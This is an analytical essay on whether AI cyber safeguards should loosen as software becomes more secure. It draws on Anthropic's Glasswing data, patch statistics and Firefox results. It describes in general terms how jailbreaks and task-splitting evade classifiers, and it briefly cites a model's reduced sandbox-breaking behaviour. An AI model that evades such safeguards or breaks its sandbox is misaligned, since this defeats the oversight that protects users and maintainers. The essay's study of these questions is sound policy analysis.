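# Whether AI Cyber Safeguards Should Be Relaxed as Software Becomes More Secure

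## What the safeguards are for and what relaxing them would mean

Cyber safeguards limit how much an AI model will help someone attack a computer system. Leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI apply them because their strongest models can read large amounts of code, find mistakes that human reviewers missed, and often turn those mistakes into working attacks. Nearly all of this ability is dual use, meaning that it helps both attackers and defenders. A company trying to repair its software searches for the same flaws as a criminal trying to break into it. How long the restrictions should last became an urgent question in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at this work. Some people see the restrictions as temporary, to be lifted once widely used software is more secure. Others point out that attackers will get equally capable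 models elsewhere, though they disagree about what that means for the restrictions.

### From a flaw to a protected user

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend to allow. FFmpeg, a free library that decodes video, contained one for sixteen years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how it arose in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Each frame of a video file consists of one or more slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mark parts that belong to none. An ordinary frame has only a handful of slices, so no real slice has that number. A deliberately malformed frame can contain a slice that does, which makes the decoder write data outside its allotted memory and crash. The marker dates from 2003 and became dangerous when the code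 was rewritten in 2010. Mythos Preview found the flaw after automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, meaning working code or steps that use the flaw to gain access or do damage. The research institute Epoch AI therefore treats finding flaws and building exploits as separate abilities. Carlini and colleagues thought a working exploit for the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to build, because the flaw lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes.

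The repair normally goes through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes only after allowing time for a patch, the change that removes the flaw. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, gives the maintainer 90 days to release a patch and, if it arrives in time, gives people another 30 days to install it. FFmpeg's maintainers patched the flaw. But FFmpeg is upstream software, code that many other products build on, and the users of those products aren't protected until the patch reaches them. A video service or television maker has to take the new version, test it and ship it, and the television's owner has to install the update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the early part of this delay, when a fix exists but product makers have not yet built it in, the "upstream patch gap".

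The gap between publishing a patch and installing it matters more than it used to, because a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, said people once had a week or two to install a fix, but now it has "got to be like minutes". Just Security, a law and policy journal, puts the usual gap at weeks to months. Any claim that software has become secure must therefore be based on installed patches, not published ones.

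### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers layer several safeguards. Anthropic lists four for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026: safety training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes these four and others, along with the weaknesses of each.

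Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples in which it declines, say, to write ransomware but still explains how to defend against it. Developers can relax this safeguard by training the model on more permissive examples. The safeguard is weak even before it is relaxed, because the training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") or some further training can bring that ability back out.

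A classifier is a separate AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Many classifiers estimate the probability that a text is dangerous, so a developer can loosen them by raising the cut-off for blocking. Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests out of caution, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a system that sends suspicious traffic to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Attackers can try to evade classifiers by splitting a malicious task into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts.

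Access rules determine who may use which capabilities. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic shipped one underlying model as two products: Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, without the classifiers that serve as cyber safeguards, for vetted defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. Vetting is difficult because credentials can be false, a legitimate company can employ a dishonest insider, and small organisations may lack the staff to qualify.

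Monitoring looks for patterns over time, such as a user whose questions gradually get closer to an exploit over an hour. A developer can relax it by keeping less data or reviewing fewer accounts, and can redesign it without changing what the model refuses. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported one such redesign in November. Conversations stay in the customer's own cloud, and the system still flags misuse that spans many requests.

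"Relaxing the safeguards" can therefore involve several separate decisions. A developer could narrow the safety margin for everyone while increasing monitoring.

### The argument for lifting restrictions

The argument that restrictions should end when software improves has three premises.

1. The harm comes from flawed software meeting a capable model. Neither does the damage alone.
2. People can reduce the number of flaws, by repairing old code and by writing better new code.
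3. When few flaws remain, restricting the model costs defenders more than it saves.

In the April newsletter post *Claude Mythos #2*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the argument that the model's abilities are too dangerous for broad release until the most important software is much more secure.

The safeguards cover more than attacks that exploit software flaws. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses for Fable 5 includes ransomware, tools that hide from antivirus programs, and phishing messages that deliver malicious files. A thief with a stolen password can log in even if the code has no mistakes. Perfect software would therefore be a reason to lift only some of the restrictions, mainly those on finding flaws and writing exploits.

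The people who built Mythos are among those optimistic that software flaws can become scarce. American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at an event in May that the model can write code that is more secure by design, and spoke of "a better world on the other side of this". Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to gain more than attackers eventually, once they use models to fix bugs before new code ships, though they warn of a tumultuous transition. Both forecasts come from Anthropic, which sells Mythos. Willis takes it as common ground that any moderately complex system has vulnerabilities, so even if the forecasts are right, some flaws will remain.

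Safeguards do hinder defenders, though how much is unclear. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, complains that filters block security teams trying to analyse attacks and that every refusal delays them, while attackers can choose a model that does not refuse. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that in June, security leaders from companies including Adobe and Zoom urged the US government to reverse its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, arguing that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. They were protesting the loss of whole models, a much broader restriction than a filter on certain requests, so their protest is weak evidence of how much filters hinder defenders.

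### What follows if attackers will get capable models anyway

Rival companies are not far behind, and users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. People draw three conclusions from this that are easy to confuse with one another.

One view is that developers should relax the safeguards now. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that tiered access does not stop attackers from getting capable models but does shut out every defender the developer did not select. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same model, and the bank wins because it can continuously scan its own source code and repair what it finds. The example works for a bank, but a hospital that runs other companies' software often has no source code to scan and has to wait for a patch, like other downstream users.

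Another conclusion is that everyone should harden software whatever happens to the restrictions. According to a commentary in the trade publication CyberScoop, many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI, and the hard part is making patches work and deploying them to key systems without causing problems. This is good advice whether or not the safeguards are relaxed, so it cannot settle whether to relax them. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* goes further and calls the present restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for long-term security, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

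Restrictions, then, give defenders time to use a capability that most attackers lack. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) defends managed access on this ground. It acknowledges that managed access delays the release of useful models to the market, leaves outsiders unable to check the developer's claims, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. The paper also argues that the head start is worthless if nobody uses it, and compares it to China's "zero Covid" policy, which held the virus off for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few of the vulnerable elderly had been vaccinated.

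The choice between "relax now" and "buy time" depends on how many attackers will get capable models, and when. In May, Amodei guessed that other AI companies were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months. Dimon thought JPMorgan could deal with the flaws in its own applications in "a year or so". If a bank with that much money needs a year, an eight-month head start will reduce the damage but not prevent it.

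Developers still add restrictions for this reason. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced new safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, after researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in its mathematics (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*). To fix the problem, everyone has to switch to different encryption standards. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

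### Four grounds for relaxing

A developer might relax a safeguard because software has become more secure, leaving a capable model less to attack. The question of whether safeguards should loosen as software improves concerns only this reason, but three others are often given in its place.

Attackers may already be able to get the same capability elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December of that year would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model would do the same thing in both cases, but today it would give an attacker no uplift, meaning no ability beyond what other tools already provide.

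Filters may become more precise, so that they stop attacks and let more legitimate work through. In April, Anthropic made better filtering its condition for releasing models as capable as Mythos Preview, saying it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. The release of Fable 5 two months later is therefore no evidence that the world's software had become safe.

A developer may also relax safeguards because it knows its users better. Anthropic says it expects Fable 5 to block exploit development and similar professional work until the company has better controls to limit access to "known good actors". OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relies on checks of identity and trust.

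### Reckoning the harm

A small calculation shows how safer software and a rival model come apart. It is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose that an unrestricted release gives 100 attackers uplift, that each goes after one target, that 20% of the targets have an unpatched flaw which the model can exploit, and that each success costs $1 million. Then

harm = attackers with uplift × share of targets with an unpatched flaw × cost per success

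which comes to 100 × 0.20 × $1 million, or $20 million.

| Situation | Attackers who gain uplift from this release | Targets with an unpatched flaw | Harm due to this release | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100 | 20% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Hardened software | 100 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| A rival model already equips 90 of the attackers | 10 | 20% | $2 million | $20 million |

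The other 90 attackers do $18 million of damage with the rival's product, so the world is no safer, even though the rival model makes this release look the most harmless of all.

Subtracting the benefit to defenders gives the net harm. If unrestricted access would save them $6 million, the release does $14 million of net harm at the starting point, but $1 million of net good once the software is hardened. The benefit may shrink too, however. If defenders used the model only to find flaws, and their benefit fell in proportion to the number of flaws, it would drop to $1.5 million and the release would still do $3.5 million of net harm. The premise that restrictions end up costing more than they save therefore depends on how much defenders gain from work that does not shrink as flaws do, such as the attack analysis that Cisco Talos has in mind. The 20% also depends on the model, since a stronger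 one will find flaws that an earlier one missed.

This way of counting comes from the marginal-risk framework that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily new defences could counter it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Using these steps, they judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for it. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically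 as models improved, and neither assumption is safe in 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks, so subtracting the benefit to defenders goes beyond it. The framework also does not specify the baseline for measuring added risk. Suppose two developers release equally capable models in the same week. Each can use the other's model as the baseline and report that its own release adds almost no risk, even though the two releases together account for the whole $20 million.

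## Project Glasswing: repairing software before releasing the model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or run important software. The effort, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws before other AI developers had a model as capable. It put into practice the argument for delaying a release to give defenders more time, and Anthropic has since published enough figures to judge how much repair the delay allowed.

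### What the model could do

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview, when a user told it to, could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for many of them. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen other findings. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, so other developers who make similar gains should expect it too.

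Mythos Preview improved most over earlier models in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous flagship, had found a set of flaws in part of the Firefox browser, and Mozilla then patched them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn those flaws into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the researchers reran the experiment.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first is a set of puzzles in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025; Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. The second is a simulated company network that the model has to take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person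 about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on another simulation, built around industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version of the model completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten.

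The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Some security specialists doubted that the model was far ahead of its rivals. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier wrote that the model's supposed superiority at finding flaws was "just not true". The security company Aisle had shown eight small open-weight models the code in which Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and all of them recognised the problem. Mowshowitz replied that knowing where to look is most of the work, and that most of these models raised too many false alarms to be usable for a wide search. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's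 Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026), Vidoc Security, which sells security tools, found that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 already offered the key building blocks, but that getting reliable results was still hard.

These results are compatible if the gap was small for recognising flaws and large for exploiting them. In that case, withholding the model hindered attackers more than it did the defenders who were left out, because attackers need a working exploit and defenders often don't.

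### Who got early access

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got the model too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more followed in June, from over 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

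Schneier on Security's April essay, *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, accepts that the largest vendors should get the model first, since they can patch widely used code before attackers catch up. But a language model works best on code that resembles its training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. Without expert help, it is probably weakest on industrial controllers, medical devices and regional banks' software. An attacker who knows one of those systems well could provide that help, but a medical-device researcher with the same knowledge had no access to the model. The essay therefore calls for structured access for academics and specialists.

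The June expansion met part of this criticism, but Glasswing still had only about 200 members. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

The essay also objects that one private company was deciding whose infrastructure to defend first, an objection that would still apply if Anthropic made better choices. If Anthropic missed something in the software that runs a hospital, patients who never had a say would suffer the consequences.

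### What the searches found

Glasswing produced two streams of findings. Partners searched their own code, and Anthropic searched open-source projects itself.

The partners' numbers are larger and harder to check. Anthropic reported on May 22 that they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them severe. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Between April and July, the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Anthropic's open-source search added 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the flaws were severe. Anthropic thinks these totals are too low because only some partners supplied data. Help Net Security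 does not report how many flaws the partners repaired.

By May 22 the model had reported 23,019 candidates in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them as severe. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that the model reports, before a person has checked it. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the candidates rated severe. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) as severe ones. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 severe flaws.

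That estimate holds only if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones, but Anthropic chose which ones to send for review and put the most severe first. In September, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that nobody outside the company had reviewed the other 21,119 candidates. In April, reviewers of a first sample of 198 reports had agreed exactly with 89% of the model's severity ratings. The later figure of 62.4% measures something different, but the drop is still a reason to distrust projections from early batches.

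Maintainers can judge findings more strictly than the reviewers do. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding counts as a true positive even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer will not fix it, for instance because the faulty code is never reached in practice. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had analysed 34 Anthropic reports. Nineteen did not describe vulnerabilities, and six described minor ones.

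Other evidence is more favorable to the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, assessed 97 severe findings from 48 projects. According to Anthropic, 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated other findings or known problems, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption library much of the internet relies on, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit, which let an engineer confirm the flaw at once. Stenberg's experience with one project does not overturn a sample of 48, but it does show that maintainers have to do the work of discovering when a report is wrong.

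Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. The company had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. As a partial remedy, it publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Once the details are public, outsiders can confirm that Anthropic had written down the same finding earlier. They cannot tell from the hashes whether the findings Anthropic sent for review were typical of the rest.

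### How much was repaired

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. The company gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the 90 days its policy allows had not passed, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overworked. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws, so it doesn't show how long the other 455 would take.

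The 90 days have since passed for every flaw reported by May, so later figures show how much the first reason explained. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the counts for flaws of all severities on May 22, and the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains updates those counts to November 2. The table also includes the numbers of candidates and outside reviews.

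| Open-source findings, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over five months, the patched share of reported flaws rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 21 a day, while maintainers patched about three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports they already have, even if no more arrived.

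The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings to maintainers without outside review, so some are false alarms. Anthropic also misses some unannounced fixes. On the other hand, it warns that users may not have installed the 629 patches that maintainers have released.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts even fewer repairs using Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 findings marked as fixed, only 15 more than the 202 Garrity had counted in early September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The dashboard's total of 629 is almost three times as high, but even by that count, maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

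Garrity also asks how Anthropic's true-positive rate could rise to 94.2% while the ledger accumulated duplicates, 1,654 by his count. This is partly because Anthropic counts repeat findings of a real flaw as true positives, so the rate is a poor guide to how many separate flaws need repair.

Companies that own their code fixed flaws much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes this speed to the companies fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. If so, open source needed support for those volunteers more than it needed a stronger model. Yet Glasswing began with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in cash donations, and in August Anthropic's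 *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another $35 million in credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches but not for volunteers to review and release them.

In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them the model's findings without human review. This removes one bottleneck, but the maintainers have to check the findings themselves. Anthropic says the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws, so the projects furthest behind on those reports will benefit least.

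### Whether the head start worked

Early signs were good for large companies repairing their own products. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Anthropic reported both examples, and neither shows how many serious flaws remained. The head start mostly added to the list of known problems in volunteer-run open-source software.

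Attack data is so far too ambiguous to settle the matter. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. One was a critical flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let strangers read a site's database. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of Glasswing. The count also excludes thousands of findings that are still secret.

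Attackers were already using AI without waiting for Mythos Preview. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed a case in which attackers used an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* reported that Jeff Williams, who founded the software security group OWASP, doubted from the start that Anthropic could keep its model out of the wrong hands.

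The best argument for the head start may be the damage an immediate release would have done. In Mowshowitz's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that publishing the model's weights in the spring would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that offering it as an online service in March, with hastily built safeguards, might have caused tens of billions. He stresses that he is not a security expert and has little confidence in the figures. The difference between his two guesses also reflects both the safeguards and keeping the weights private, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards.

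### What Anthropic was waiting for

In April, Anthropic made better safeguards its condition for releasing the model, though Mowshowitz thought the company was waiting for safer software. In May, it wrote that it had not released a model of this class because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June, it added that safeguards also had to be precise because cyber skills are dual use. Anthropic did not specify in any of these statements how much software repair would be enough to allow a release.

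Anthropic wanted the repairs done quickly, before other companies had similar models. In June, it expected those models to arrive within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The repairs were a way to prepare for them, whatever Anthropic did with its own model.

Anthropic's later actions fit its stated condition for release. In June, within weeks of reporting that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 severe flaws, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public behind cyber filters. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, had recommended something similar in April. He wanted Anthropic to release Mythos with safeguards that refused too much at first, because a developer learns far more about a model once the public is using it. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that defenders first needed time to secure at least the major software. Barak's proposal was closer than Mowshowitz's position to Anthropic's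 condition, and he differed from the company mainly over whether the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic replaced one restriction, withholding the model, with another, filtering its answers. This matters to anyone deciding when to relax safeguards, because if Anthropic had been waiting for software to be repaired, each batch of patches would have been a step towards fewer restrictions. Anthropic has not said how many patches would justify removing the filters.

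Anthropic expects defenders to gain more in the end, assuming that the advantage goes to whichever side gets the most out of these models. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage in the short term, if developers release models carelessly, and defenders could have it later, because they can direct their resources more efficiently. They point to fuzzers, automated testing tools that once raised similar fears and now mostly help defenders. By June Anthropic hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders". In its May update it was more cautious about the years in between, warning of new risks while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. The dashboard shows this pattern in open-source software.

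The advantage may also be uneven. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects companies such as Google to suffer fewer breaches, but worries about hospitals and local governments that do not regularly install updates. They can benefit from the repairs only if they run software maintained by better-funded organisations and install its updates.

Mowshowitz describes three ways the contest between attackers and defenders could go. If careful analysis can make a program permanently secure, the danger is temporary, and restrictions could end when it does. If each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need early access to every new generation so they can find and fix flaws again. In the worst case, an attacker can concentrate on a single weak point while defenders must protect everything, so defenders need a lasting advantage in resources as well as a head start.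 He thinks the world is in at least the second situation. Carlini and colleagues' forecast is compatible with that view only if defenders keep getting the stronger models first and can repair the flaws they find before the next model arrives.

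## Microsoft, Firefox and whether software flaws run out

Glasswing's open-source backlog came mostly from a shortage of volunteer labour. Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pay engineers to repair their own code, and both searched it heavily with AI in 2026. They are therefore a better test of whether repair can make flaws scarce. If the number of remaining flaws does not fall at organisations with this much money and access, it is unlikely to fall in a regional hospital's software.

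### Microsoft's monthly count

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of the month. TechTarget's *Over 600 CVEs* reports an average of 78 fixed flaws a month in 2022 and 103 in 2025. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, counted 163 in April 2026, 138 in May and 208 in June, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026). In July the count rose to 621.

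| 2026 release | Flaws fixed | Critical flaws | Flaws already under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | 398 | 62 | 1 |
| September | 972 | 113 | 2 |
| October | 1,415 | 85 | 1 |
| November | about 1,090 | 63 | 1 |

The totals come from the Zero Day Initiative. September's other two figures come from Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), which counted 974 flaws that month. December's release is due on the 8th. Tallies differ slightly because Microsoft also lists flaws in online services and in browser code it shares with Google's Chrome. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621 flaws and mentions about 480 more in browsers. A news report that Schneier on Security quoted in September gave about 620 for August, but that is almost certainly July's number, since Zero Day Initiative's *The August 2026 Security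 Update Review* (2026) counted 398 and Qualys counted 400.

Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that October's release alone exceeded Microsoft's previous record for a whole year, 1,261 fixes in 2020. Microsoft credits AI for the increase. In its scanning system, MDASH, models from several families debate each suspected flaw, and a second stage then tries to prove that the remaining flaws are real before an engineer sees them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Warns of Increase in Number of Security Updates* reports that the company told customers in July to expect larger updates and called them evidence that defenders were getting better.

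Software flaws may be running out, but a patch count measures how many were fixed, and the argument for lifting restrictions depends on how many are left. A company that fixes 1,000 flaws in a month has removed half of them if it started with 2,000, but only 2% if it started with 50,000. The count also depends on how hard the company searched and how many fixes its engineers could finish. November's drop could mean that Microsoft is running out of flaws, or only that its engineers cleared a backlog of fixes in October. Microsoft's count also fell from July to August, then more than doubled in September.

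The severity figures are a little more informative. The share of flaws that were critical fell from about one in six in August to about one in seventeen in November. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, also counted 30 flaws that could let an attack spread from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything, down from 59 in October. This pattern would appear if a company were running out of its worst flaws, but also if it had widened its search to obscure components, where flaws are rarely critical, before finishing with the exposed ones.

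Attacks have not risen with the number of known flaws. By November 2026, the public catalogue had gained some 95,000 flaws from all vendors that year, while the US cybersecurity agency had added 217 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop that AI was creating "larger haystacks" without finding more needles. If so, most of Microsoft's 5,100 fixes this year removed flaws that nobody would have used. Childs's less comforting explanation for the low number of attacks on unpatched flaws is that AI is better at working out a flaw from its patch than at finding one in software whose source code is secret, so attackers can wait for the patch.

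Most of the flaws that attackers use are in other kinds of products. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that operating systems, browsers, servers and similar software account for roughly 40% of the flaws exploited in 2026. Another 44% are in devices at the edge of a network and in tools for managing computers remotely. Even if Windows and every browser had no flaws left, attackers could still use more than half of the flaws they exploited this year.

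### Firefox after several rounds

Firefox is more useful than Windows for this question because Mozilla has searched it repeatedly with successive models from one developer. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in version 148 and Mythos Preview found 271 in version 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, and one had been in the code for 15 years.

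Mozilla's Bobby Holley said the team had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and he expected a world "where we can finally find them all", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. His observation matters more than his forecast, because if the model was finding ordinary flaws that people had lacked the time to look for, the supply should run out at some point.

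Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant, thought Mozilla was exaggerating what Mythos had added. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), he ran two cheaper Anthropic models for two minutes, for 75 cents, and reported eight vulnerabilities, two of which Mythos had also found. His test supports the view that weaker models could have found some of the 271, but it is far too small to show how many.

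By November, Mozilla had been through several more rounds. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Brian Grinstead, a senior Mozilla engineer, said that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" and that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Both can be true if each model finds most of the bugs it is able to find and the next model can find more. Grinstead did not say how much computing time each search used, so part of the doubling may come from longer searches.

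The public record cannot show whether Firefox has fewer flaws than it used to. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* explains that Mozilla's April advisory for version 150 listed all those flaws under only 41 catalogue entries, because three entries bundled many memory errors together. Version 160, in November, fixed almost 100 entries, about half of them high severity. That is more entries than in April, but it may well be fewer individual flaws.

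Anthropic has also tested its models on 1,829 previously published flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Mythos 5.2 therefore missed about 190 known flaws, so a program can still contain flaws after the model stops finding them.

### A finite pool or one that refills

Bruce Schneier predicted in September that the number of flaws found would keep rising as AI improved, then fall as the flaws ran out. He said it was unknown how high the number would go, when it would start to fall, or how fast. Schneier on Security describes the surge so far as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers.

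Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, was less sure in April that a decline would come. In his optimistic scenario, AI is one step past human ability and faces a "huge but finite pool of flaws". In his pessimistic one, every new model brings classes of flaw that nobody had imagined. He told Platformer, in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that it was hard to predict which would happen because people were trying to model superhuman thinking. Holley's remark about elite researchers supports the optimistic view for Mythos Preview. Grinstead's doubling is a reason to doubt that this view will hold for later models, although subtler bugs are not the same as new classes of bug.

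Researchers debated whether software flaws run out long before AI could find them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla studied flaws in several operating systems and found no clear evidence that they were running out. He concluded that if there are so many flaws that an attacker is unlikely to find the same one as a defender, fixing that flaw prevents few attacks, while publishing the patch reveals it to attackers.

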